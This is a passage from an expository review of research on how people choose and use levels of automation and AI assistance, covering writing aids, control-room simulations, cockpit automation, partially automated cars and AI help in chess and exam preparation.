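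Sentence suggestions made the writing slightly worse and paragraph suggestions made it slightly better, so quality did not rise steadily with the amount of help. Dhillon and colleagues think that sentence suggestions interrupt writers, who have to leave their own argument to consider a fragment of someone else's. A suggested paragraph can develop a complete idea and give them something to build on. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

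Paragraph suggestions most helped people who didn't write regularly, raising the quality of their texts by 0.53 points. Regular writers gained only 0.07 points, and professional writers showed no significant change. But only about 5% of participants were professionals, so the study could easily have missed an effect on them.

Writers' sense of ownership fell as the AI offered longer pieces of text, averaging about 19 out of 20 for people writing alone, 16 with sentence suggestions and 14 with paragraph suggestions. Satisfaction fell by about 2 points with either kind of help. Dhillon and colleagues suggest that people value a text less when they have put less effort into it, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, paragraph suggestions should have lowered satisfaction more than sentence suggestions, and they did not. Writers also reported no significant change in workload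 with either kind of help.

The experiment provides little evidence about later skill. Dhillon and colleagues report that quality dropped when people returned to writing alone after using paragraph suggestions, and they suspect over-reliance. But the suggestions had raised quality, so some drop was likely even if nobody had come to depend on them. A better test would compare people writing alone after using AI with people who had not used it yet. Studies of help buttons in chess and exam preparation test the effect on learning more directly.

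### Assigned levels and real choices

In all three experiments, the researchers largely determined the level of help, so the ratings show how people felt about each arrangement after a short trial, not how often they would choose it. Nobody named Agent Play as a favourite, but several players found the puzzle easy enough to solve alone. The same people might want the AI to take over a boss fight they had lost repeatedly. Someone who felt little ownership of an AI-assisted essay might still use paragraph suggestions for a routine report.

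General surveys don't fill this gap. GamesRadar+ cites a survey commissioned by Microsoft in which 79% of gamers were "open to help from AI" in some form. Microsoft did not explain how it selected the 1,500 respondents or what kind of help it asked about. A player who wants an occasional hint and one who wants the AI to finish the game could both have agreed.

The Rush Hour experiment came closest to recording a real choice, because people in both assisted groups decided how many moves to buy. The researchers also asked the unassisted group what help they would have liked. Fifteen of the 22 wanted small nudges or clues, often no more than a single move, and one said that hints "take away the satisfaction of solving" a puzzle. People who could buy moves bought more than six at a time on average. The comparison is loose, because these were different people and the AI offered moves but no clues.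 Still, people who are stuck and losing money every second may take more help than they would ask for in a questionnaire.

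## Simulated control rooms where operators choose the level of automation

Control-room operators watch a mostly automatic process and step in when something goes wrong. Researchers have simulated this work on desktop computers, let people set the level of automation, and recorded their choices. Some sessions last for hours, long enough for people to form habits. Most people settle on one middle level and stay there. Having the choice seems to make them more confident, but there is little sign that it improves their performance. In a fast-moving task, choosing a level became a burden.

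### A spacecraft cabin with up to six levels

Sauer, Chavaillaz and colleagues used AutoCAMS, a simulation in which the operator looks after the air in a spacecraft cabin. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits. Occasionally a part fails, and the operator has to find the fault, keep the cabin safe in the meantime and order the right repair. The simulation offered up to six levels of automation, from low levels that left most of this work to the operator to high levels that left very little.

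*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pools five experiments with 154 people. About 95% of them had a clear favourite level, which they used more than half the time. They strongly preferred the middle levels to those near either end of the scale. Most rarely switched levels, and when they did, the change was usually small.

Most people in these experiments chose a level of automation and then left it alone. Few turned the help up when busy and down when things were quiet, which is the behavior engineers often assume when they justify adaptable automation. The pooled results can't show whether people had found the level that suited them best or had just stopped looking for a better one.

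In a related experiment with 40 people, most chose a level of automation that took over most tasks but left them the decision. This resembles level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts only with the operator's approval. Preferences still varied a good deal, which is an argument for letting operators choose, since any fixed level would suit only some of them.

### Complacency when the automation works

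The 40-person experiment mainly tested how people cope when automation becomes more or less reliable. During three hours of training, some participants used automation that was always right, and others used automation that was right half the time. They then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was right either always or 60% of the time.

Unreliable automation lowered performance and self-confidence, while reliable automation made people complacent about checking it. Their experience in training made little difference to either result.

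Complacency does no harm in a session where the automation never fails, because there is no error to miss. But operators can't know in advance whether it will fail, and the habit becomes dangerous when it does.

Training can correct some of this. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 24 people on a simulation with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen it miss faults became less complacent about its alarms and made fewer omission errors, in which an operator does nothing because no alarm has sounded. But they were no more careful about its diagnoses and made as many commission errors as the others, in which an operator acts on wrong advice. People may learn to check the function they have seen fail without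 becoming more careful about the rest of the system.

### Operators compared with automatic switching

An experiment with 36 people compared three ways of changing the level of automation in the cabin simulation. One group set the level themselves. For a second group, the system changed it when certain events occurred, and for a third, according to the operator's performance. After three hours of training, everyone worked for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in loud noise.

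None of the three arrangements produced clearly better performance. People who set their own level managed the system more actively and felt more confident, as expected from self-determination theory. People whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other groups. They may have taken each change as a sign that they were doing badly, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

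Each group had about 12 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in performance. Still, a designer could reasonably favour user control because it did no measurable harm, people felt better about it, and a system that the user adjusts is probably easier to build than one that has to detect when the user is struggling.

### When choosing becomes an extra task

User control did worse in a faster task. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues gave students several jobs modelled on a pilot's. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on cross hairs, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons, and watched four gauges for faults that the system had failed to correct.

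In one experiment, half the students could press the space bar to have the computer take over the joystick task for ten seconds. The researchers paired each of them with a partner who received the same automation at the same moments but could not control it. Any difference between the two groups should therefore come from having the choice.

In a separate experiment, scalp electrodes measured students' brain activity. A computer used the strength of three kinds of brain wave to calculate an engagement index, 20β/(α + θ), and switched the joystick task between manual and automatic control to keep the index steady. These students also had partners who received the same switches regardless of their own brain activity.

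| Who controlled the switching | Workload (higher means more) | Fuel error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The student, with a button | 73.5 | 182.8 |
| Nobody in this group (partners of button users) | 60.5 | 127.7 |
| The brain-signal system | 58.6 | 159.8 |
| Nobody in this group (partners of the brain-signal group) | 63.3 | 146.3 |

Students with the button reported a higher workload and managed the fuel worse than their partners, and both differences were statistically significant. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the students having to keep judging their own performance to decide whether they needed help, which took attention away from the fuel tanks. This extra task may also explain the help button's lower ratings in the Rush Hour experiment.

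The comparison between the button and the brain-signal system is weaker because the two were tested in separate experiments. Students were not randomly assigned to one system or the other, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in how they used the rating scale. Only one group wore electrodes. Each button press also gave exactly ten seconds of help, while the brain-signal system could leave the automation on for longer or shorter periods. Only the difference in workload between the two systems was significant.

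Neither set of partners had any control, and their average workload was similar, at 60.5 and 63.3. Differences between the samples are therefore unlikely to explain the whole 15-point gap between the button and the brain-signal system. But the brain-signal group did not report significantly less workload than its own partners, so the gap is stronger evidence against the button than for the brain-signal system.

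Students who pressed the button more often did worse at the joystick task. Bailey and colleagues suggest that pressing it distracted them, but students who were already struggling may have pressed it more. Most students used the automation about 7% of the time, although a few used it as much as 40% of the time.

The button offered no middle level, which may explain why this reluctance seems at odds with the preference for middle levels in the cabin simulation. Students could either do the joystick task themselves or give it up completely for ten seconds, and people who dislike both extremes may well choose manual control if they have no other option. The burden of choosing may also depend on how often people have to do it. An operator who picks a level and keeps it for an hour makes far fewer decisions than a student who has to ask for help ten seconds at a time.

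### Chosen and assigned levels

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, asked whether people who choose their level of automation do as well as people who are assigned one. Participants watched lines on a screen and listened to tones through earphones, and had to pick out those that were slightly shorter than the rest. A computer judged the same signals and was right 90% of the time.

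| Level | How person and computer share the task |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person answers without help |
| 2 | The person answers, sees the computer's answer, and may then change their own |
| 3 | Level 2 for signals on the left, level 4 for signals on the right |
| 4 | The computer answers, and the person has three seconds to veto it |
| 5 | The computer answers and the person can't change it |

In the first experiment, 36 students could choose freely among levels 1 to 4. The researchers reserved level 5 for tasks that the student was not responsible for. Students hardly used level 3, perhaps because following two rules at once took too much effort. They handed over more work when they were busier, spending 41% of their time at level 4 when they judged lines and tones together, compared with 30% when they judged only lines or only tones.

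The researchers had chosen students who scored very high or very low on a questionnaire about attentional control, the ability to focus and to shift attention between tasks. Low scorers tended to use level 4 more, and high scorers tended to work alone more, but the overall difference in their choices was not significant.

A second experiment assigned 32 other students to level 2 or level 4 and did not let them change it. Thropp and colleagues compared how well the two groups told targets from other signals, using a measure called *d′*:

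*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of targets that the person correctly identifies, and *F* is the share of other signals that the person wrongly calls targets. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0, and a higher score means the person is better at telling targets from other signals.

| Average *d′* | Tones | Lines |
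|---|---|---|
| Students who chose their level | 2.16 | 1.14 |
| Students with an assigned level | 2.84 | 1.37 |

Thropp and colleagues conclude that people performed better at a fixed level, and that operators may want a different amount of control from what they need. They suggest that choosing and switching levels took effort, or that students preferred a way of working that was not the most effective.

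This conclusion also rests on comparing two separate experiments whose averages don't measure quite the same thing. The assigned group's averages count only final answers, after any help from the computer, while the choosers' averages also include answers they gave before seeing the computer's. When choosers judged lines and tones together, their score for lines was 1.04 before the computer's advice and 1.25 after it, which is much closer to the assigned group's 1.37. Fixed levels may still have been better, but probably by less than the difference in the table.

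The comparison between the two assigned levels is more trustworthy because the researchers allocated students to them at random. Students at level 4 had an average *d′* of 2.27, compared with 1.77 at level 2. Assigning a level can therefore help or hurt, depending on the level, and a designer who picked level 2 would have lost much of the benefit.

The computer correctly classified 90% of targets and 90% of other signals, so its hit rate (*H*) was 0.9 and its false-alarm rate (*F*) was 0.1, which gives a *d′* of about 2.56. A student who chose level 4 and never vetoed the computer would have matched that score. The average student at level 4 scored lower, so the vetoes seem to have lowered scores overall.

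Students needed the computer most for the lines, where their own judgement was poor. With tones, the assigned group's average of 2.84 was higher than the computer could reach alone. The choosers used level 4 more for lines than for tones, so they turned to the computer where it helped most, but many didn't rely on it enough.

### Choosing explanations and robot speed

Operators can also choose how much a system explains. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) asked people to pick the best uncrewed vehicle for a series of missions, with recommendations from an automated adviser that was sometimes wrong. People received a little information about the adviser's reasoning, more information, or a choice between the two.

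When people could ask for more information, they did so on 41% of missions. They were more likely to ask when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would have worse consequences. Having the choice did not help them judge when to follow the advice. In principle, the consequences of a mistake should matter as much as the difficulty of the decision, so if a system relies on people to ask for explanations, they may check some risky decisions too little.

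In this experiment, though, people who always received more information were no more accurate either, only faster. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results with those of their earlier experiments on the same task, more information did improve accuracy and increase trust. If the combined result is right, people who ask for more information on fewer than half of missions are missing a benefit, but the new experiment alone can't show that they chose badly.

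In the factory experiment reported in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot. The robot either adjusted its speed based on how close the person was, let the person change the speed with buttons, or ran at a constant speed.

Automatic adjustment gave the fastest production times, and people working with it also felt more absorbed in the work and thought the workplace suited them better. Those with the buttons reported more autonomy but also more demanding work. Working with the robot was a better experience under both arrangements than at the fixed speed. The sample was too small to show which arrangement is preferable, but the pattern fits the button experiment, in which control also brought extra work.

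Workers in some jobs might welcome the higher demands. Assembly work can be monotonous, and a worker with little else to decide may like choosing the speed. A pilot or operator dealing with several alarms is less likely to want another decision to make.

### Why recovery can be harder at high levels

People who delegate more usually have less to do while the automation works, but they may be less prepared when it fails. Suppose a valve in the spacecraft cabin sticks and the automatic controller does not detect it. An operator who has been controlling the oxygen by hand will have watched the readings closely and have a good idea of how they normally respond. An operator who has only watched the automation must first notice the problem, then work out what the system has been doing, and then decide what to do. Less situation awareness slows each of these steps, and lack of practice can also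 make the response worse.

Engineering psychologists call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The main evidence for it is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It combined 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with less situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed.

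Automation doesn't always lower situation awareness. In an experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), having the computer choose between options raised situation awareness and reduced workload, but improved performance only slightly.

The operators who preferred to keep the decision and leave most of the other work to the machine may therefore have been poorly prepared for a failure. They may have felt in charge because they had the final say, but handing over the execution was what harmed recovery in Endsley and Kaber's experiment. The cabin operators had a different task, so they may have been better prepared than this comparison suggests. Researchers could test this by letting operators settle on their preferred level and then making the automation fail without warning.

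The meta-analysis doesn't show how large the danger is for people who choose their own level. Unlike people at a fixed level, they can turn the automation down for a while if they feel out of touch with the process. But operators in the cabin experiments rarely switched levels, so it would be unwise to count on this happening before a failure.

### The dispute over realistic plants

Most of this research used students and simplified tasks, and critics doubt that it applies to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis included people who weren't students. More automation was associated with better routine performance among airline pilots but worse among military personnel doing an unfamiliar job. It made no consistent difference among air traffic controllers or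 in another military group. Only the study of air traffic controllers measured recovery from a failure, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning think large industrial systems behave too unpredictably for a model based on simple tasks to predict how operators will perform. They reached this view after two decades of simulator research on realistic process-control tasks, and presented four of their own studies in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

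Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the trade-off directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected changes in workload and in performance during failures did not appear.

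Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the assistant itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. The assistant was a computer system that helped crews follow procedures. It kept working during the simulated failure, when a valve in the plant failed to close. A crew with a more capable assistant might well handle a broken valve better.

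They also criticise the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important different readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved at higher levels of automation. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have been too small to detect a difference in how crews handled the failure.

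The objection about what failed seems decisive about recovery, because the crews never had to manage without the assistant. But it doesn't make the laboratory findings evidence about professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis included few real operators and that the question remains open for complex workplaces. The trade-off is well supported for beginners doing simple tasks but uncertain for trained crews.

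According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepts that individual experiments have given inconsistent results and wants research to address more realistic problems. But he would keep the models because designers find them useful and have nothing better. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) calls for fuller descriptions of how people respond to different levels, which could support more detailed frameworks. As an example, Kaber added detail to the official levels of driving automation.

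Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detailed models will help, because these would need large amounts of data on human performance, and they don't expect researchers ever to collect enough. They also don't think engineers should keep using a poor model just because nobody has offered a better one. In their view, attachment to levels of automation discourages people from looking for alternatives and leaves practical questions unanswered, such as whether a crew should deal with one automated assistant or several.

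Airlines provide useful evidence for the design of adjustable systems. According to a report by the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines began with policies that ranked automation in a simple series of levels. They found that the ranking didn't match how cockpit automation works, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

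## Pilots and drivers who decide when automation is on

Airline pilots and drivers of partly automated cars can change the level of assistance during the task, and they stay responsible for the result at every level. Automation can make both groups less safe because people who rarely do a job by hand may forget how to do it, and people who supervise a machine may stop watching it. Practice helps people keep their skills, but it doesn't fix inattention.

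### Cockpit functions that pilots can switch separately

The autopilot steers the aircraft, and the autothrottle controls engine power. The flight director calculates and displays how the pilot should steer, but the pilot moves the controls. Pilots enter the route's waypoints, altitudes and speeds into the flight management computer in advance, and the computer tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg by itself. Another system monitors the instruments and engines and warns the crew about failures.

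A pilot who turns off the autopilot and keeps the flight director on steers by hand but doesn't have to decide which way to steer. With both off, the pilot flies on "raw data", reading the basic instruments and working out each correction. Two pilots who report flying by hand may therefore have practised quite different skills.

### What airline pilots remembered

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. They flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (breaking off a landing and climbing away) with different systems switched off. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

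The 16 pilots' hand-eye skills had mostly lasted. During arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 8% of cases with the autopilot, 23% when they steered with the flight director, and 15% on raw data. These differences were not statistically significant. Missed approaches were harder. Pilots failed to meet 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown arrangements and 2 of 32 in the other. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all these aids off, so the skills seem to survive long periods with little use.

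The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight management computer.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for a missed approach | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after a missed approach | 6 of 16 |

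Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next. None had recently practised this kind of navigation.

The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. Pilots almost always noticed something was wrong, but about a third did not compare a faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. Twelve of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew on until the control column shook to warn of a stall, a dangerous loss of lift. Half the pilots set off this warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

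About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing, but lose them if they stop paying attention after setting the route.

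This explanation is plausible, but the correlations come from only 16 people, and pilots who are easily distracted may have been worse at these tasks all along. The experiment also had no earlier scores, so it can't show how much skill each pilot had lost. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study that gives better evidence of forgetting. Pilots in that study were tested after training and again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had held up, but their memory for procedures and similar mental skills had declined significantly.

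### Official guidance on flying by hand

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addresses both kinds of skill in *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance for airlines that it still lists as active. The guidance asks airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand, occasionally for whole departures and arrivals, and potentially for entire flights. It also says pilots should practise with different combinations of the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director. This advice fits the view of Casner and colleagues that following a flight director by hand probably doesn't keep a pilot's instrument-reading skills sharp.

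The FAA gives two main reasons for pilots to practice flying by hand more. They usually do so only during take-off and landing, and accident and incident reports show that manual skills have declined. The reports also show that errors in unusual situations often involve poor thinking rather than poor handling. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reported that the agency's draft cited persistent "vulnerabilities" in how crews manage automation. These reports are a good reason for more practice, but they don't test how much hand-flying would prevent accidents.

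The captain decides when to fly by hand, taking into account the weather, traffic, time of day, crew experience and the state of the aircraft. The FAA advises airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This leaves pilots free to choose a suitable moment, but a pilot who dislikes hand-flying could keep finding reasons to put it off.

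Simulator training gives pilots a minimum of manual flying practice, however they choose to use automation on regular flights. US rules require airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand, including flying without reliable airspeed readings. The FAA also recommends surprise exercises, because pilots may do well on a familiar test without having the broader skill. In the 747 experiment, pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues think the pilots' training may have covered only a few familiar failures.

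### How drivers' attention changes

Partial automation in a car combines adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed and the distance to the car ahead, with lane centring, which steers. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Drivers usually switch the system on for a stretch of motorway and then off again, so they choose the level of assistance many times a week.

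*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 people who borrowed Volvo S90s for four weeks. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained them to use Volvo's partial automation, Pilot Assist, and then let them decide when to use it. Cameras recorded how often the drivers did something else that needed their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or holding a phone.

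The study had three groups because Volvo updated the software twice while it was running.

| Share of time spent on such activities | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, driving manually | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group A, with Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B, driving manually | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group B, with Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C, driving manually | 15.2% | 18.7% |
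| Group C, with Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they didn't trust it yet. By the last two weeks they were more distracted with it. Group C's drivers were distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the start. They had the newest software, heard more about the system's benefits during training, and drove more than twice as much as either other group. Any of these differences could explain their behaviour.

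Group B's rise in distraction was statistically significant, but the group used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so a few unusual trips could have had a large effect. Group A's overall rise was not significant, but the share of Pilot Assist time its drivers spent with both hands off the wheel rose significantly, from 0.5% to 6.2%.

Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may turn on Pilot Assist first. The automation may then have made the distraction seem acceptable without causing it. Such choices may partly explain the difference in distraction between manual and assisted driving. Even so, a distracted driver is poorly prepared to take over, like a control-room operator who has to work out what the automation was doing before responding to a failure.

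### Reminders and lockouts

Most cars with partial automation monitor the driver and limit how much the driver can disengage from driving. They may measure force on the steering wheel, detect hands on it, or track the driver's head or eyes with a camera. If the driver seems inattentive, the car issues warnings and may eventually slow down and block the automation from being turned back on. Drivers can therefore choose partial automation but can't openly use it as if the car drove itself.

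In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues studied these limits with 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. The car first showed a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, and in the last stage it slowed down and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

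| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders only, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts in the whole group | 9 | 1 |

The drivers learned to respond before the reminders escalated, but they also needed more reminders. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time they had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before they had to react.

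The reminders did have a short-term effect. Drivers had no hands on the wheel 48% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder and 35% in the ten seconds after it. The fall in lockouts is also encouraging, but one person accounted for 12 of the 16. Every driver received reminders, so the study can't show how attentive the same drivers would have been without them.

One weakness was that the sensor measured turning force, not attention. Among the first-stage reminders that researchers could check on video, more than half came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers could also stop a reminder by turning a scroll wheel or nudging the steering wheel with a knee. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that such a system can teach people that "paying attention means nudging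 the steering wheel every few seconds". A driver who does this without looking up resembles someone who approves a coding agent's requests without reading them.

The cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it to monitor attention at the time. A camera should be harder to fool than a check that drivers can pass by nudging the wheel. But it can't detect what someone is thinking, so a driver could face the road while their mind wandered, as the pilots' minds did.

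### Partial automation and crash rates

Automatic emergency braking also takes control of the car, but only in an emergency, and most drivers leave it on. IIHS (2024) reviewed evidence that it prevents crashes and found little evidence that partial automation adds any benefit.

The institute's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019. Claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for cars with collision warnings and automatic braking. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction. Among BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, those with warnings and braking had 13% fewer such claims, and partial automation brought no significant further reduction.

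Claims data include many low-speed collisions, which could hide a benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the kinds that partial automation could prevent. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, cars with partial automation hit the vehicle in front 62% less often, and cars with only warnings and automatic braking did so 49% less often. Partial automation therefore seemed to help.

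But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use the system. The cars with partial automation were also more likely to have good headlights, and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. Better headlights, or differences between the buyers, probably explain at least part of the gap. Cicchino found no significant effect of partial automation on lane-departure crashes in BMWs.

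Neither dataset records whether the automation was on at the time of a crash. The cars are also old, and newer systems may be safer. The evidence therefore doesn't show that partial automation is dangerous, only that drivers shouldn't count on it to make them safer the way automatic braking does.

### Tesla's driving styles and federal investigations

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can handle city streets as well as motorways but still requires the driver to supervise. It lets the driver choose a driving style. In October 2025, the choices ranged from Sloth, the most cautious, to Mad Max, which drove faster and changed lanes more often. That month, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information about Mad Max.

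A faster driving style can make supervision harder, even though the car does the same share of the driving. During a two-second glance away from the road, a car travels about 190 feet at 65 miles per hour and about 235 feet at 80. Tesla does not appear to have published crash rates for each style, so it isn't clear whether drivers who choose a faster one compensate by paying more attention.

In October 2025, NHTSA also opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, according to the Chinese news report *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (Sina, 2026). Cars using the system had run red lights and driven into lanes for oncoming traffic. The evaluation is an early step and does not mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective.

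In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in NHTSA's records. The crash reports listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged, which doesn't establish that the system caused the crash. The public versions leave out information, making it hard for outsiders to judge what happened.

A Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance (TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). Federal crash investigators found that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Drivers need to be able to override the automation, but this also lets them change the level of assistance with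 one movement of the foot, perhaps without intending to.

### Assistance that preserves practice

Better monitoring may keep a driver's eyes on the road, but it gives the driver no practice at steering. Learners need time at the controls, and they may crash if they practise without help. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) developed a form of driving assistance meant to keep learners safe while still letting them learn.

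Ordinary shared control blends the learner's actions with those of an expert program:

combined action = α × expert's action + (1 − α) × learner's action

The machine's share of control is α. If α is 0.8 and the expert would turn the wheel 10 degrees to the right while the learner would keep it straight, the car applies 8 degrees of right steering. The learner may take the corner well and wrongly conclude that keeping the wheel straight was correct.

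Proximal State Nudging estimates where the learner has most to gain from practice. For each situation, such as a position and speed on a racetrack, it compares how well learners are likely to do with help and without it. A small difference means that the situation is too easy, or so hard that even help makes little difference. A large difference suggests that the learner could improve there. The program steers the learner towards such situations while still trying to complete the task well. It also reduces its own share of control there, according to the formula

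α′ = α × (1 − φ)

where φ is the estimated potential for learning, on a scale from 0 to 1. With α at 0.8 and φ at 0.5, the machine's share falls to 0.4. On a sharp bend, for example, the program might send a slow learner in wide, while a faster one would work on the part after the middle of the bend.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half drove laps of a two-mile racetrack and half practised parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with ordinary shared control at α = 0.8, and ten alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising.

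On the racetrack, lap times improved about five times as much after Proximal State Nudging as after ordinary shared control. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but their driving became less smooth and less like an expert's than the Proximal State Nudging group's, and they had more than twice as many collisions during practice. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the people who practised alone focused on speed and neglected other parts of good driving.

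In the parking task, Proximal State Nudging showed its clearest benefit when people had to start from an unfamiliar angle. They improved more than seven times as much as people who had practised with ordinary shared control, although a ratio can be this large because the comparison group hardly improved. During practice, people using Proximal State Nudging had fewer collisions than those who practised alone, but people using ordinary shared control had fewer still.

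The results suggest that assistance can be designed to teach more while keeping some of its safety benefit. But each experiment lasted only about an hour, so it tested whether beginners picked up a skill, not whether experienced drivers kept one over months of using automation. The participants also couldn't choose their level of help. A car could offer such assistance as a practice mode, but drivers would still have to choose to use it, as pilots have to choose to switch off the autopilot.

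## AI help on demand in a chess course and in exam preparation

The learner drivers on the simulated racetrack could not choose how much help they received. Two other experiments gave learners some of that control, with opposite results. Chess students who could ask an AI for the best move learned less than half as much as those who couldn't. University students who could question an AI tutor whenever they liked did better on a test than students without one. The most likely reasons for the difference are that the chess AI did what students were supposed to practise, and that the chess students were free to practise less.

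### A button that reveals the best move

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025) describes the chess experiment. According to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), the participants were 216 chess-club members with at least a year of training, and about half were 18 or younger. They practised at home for 12 weeks, with reminders from their coaches. Each could earn $10 plus bonuses of up to $150.

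The students played against a chess program set to their own level. At critical moments, the platform alerted them that a best move existed without revealing it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them the one they had missed and explained it. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' page about the platform, everyone received these alerts and this feedback. The only difference was that one randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move before they played, along with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

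Students without the button improved their performance by 64%, and students with it improved by 30%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an article by one of the researchers. The button group played better in training games but substantially worse when tested without AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* adds that the gap remained weeks after training ended.

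Students with the button asked for about 5 moves per game in the first week and 11 per game by the twelfth, or one every three to four moves. They knew this was bad for them. One said using it "won't win me games against humans later on". Many also said the button took away their sense of accomplishment, which may be why they played 24% fewer training games than the other group.

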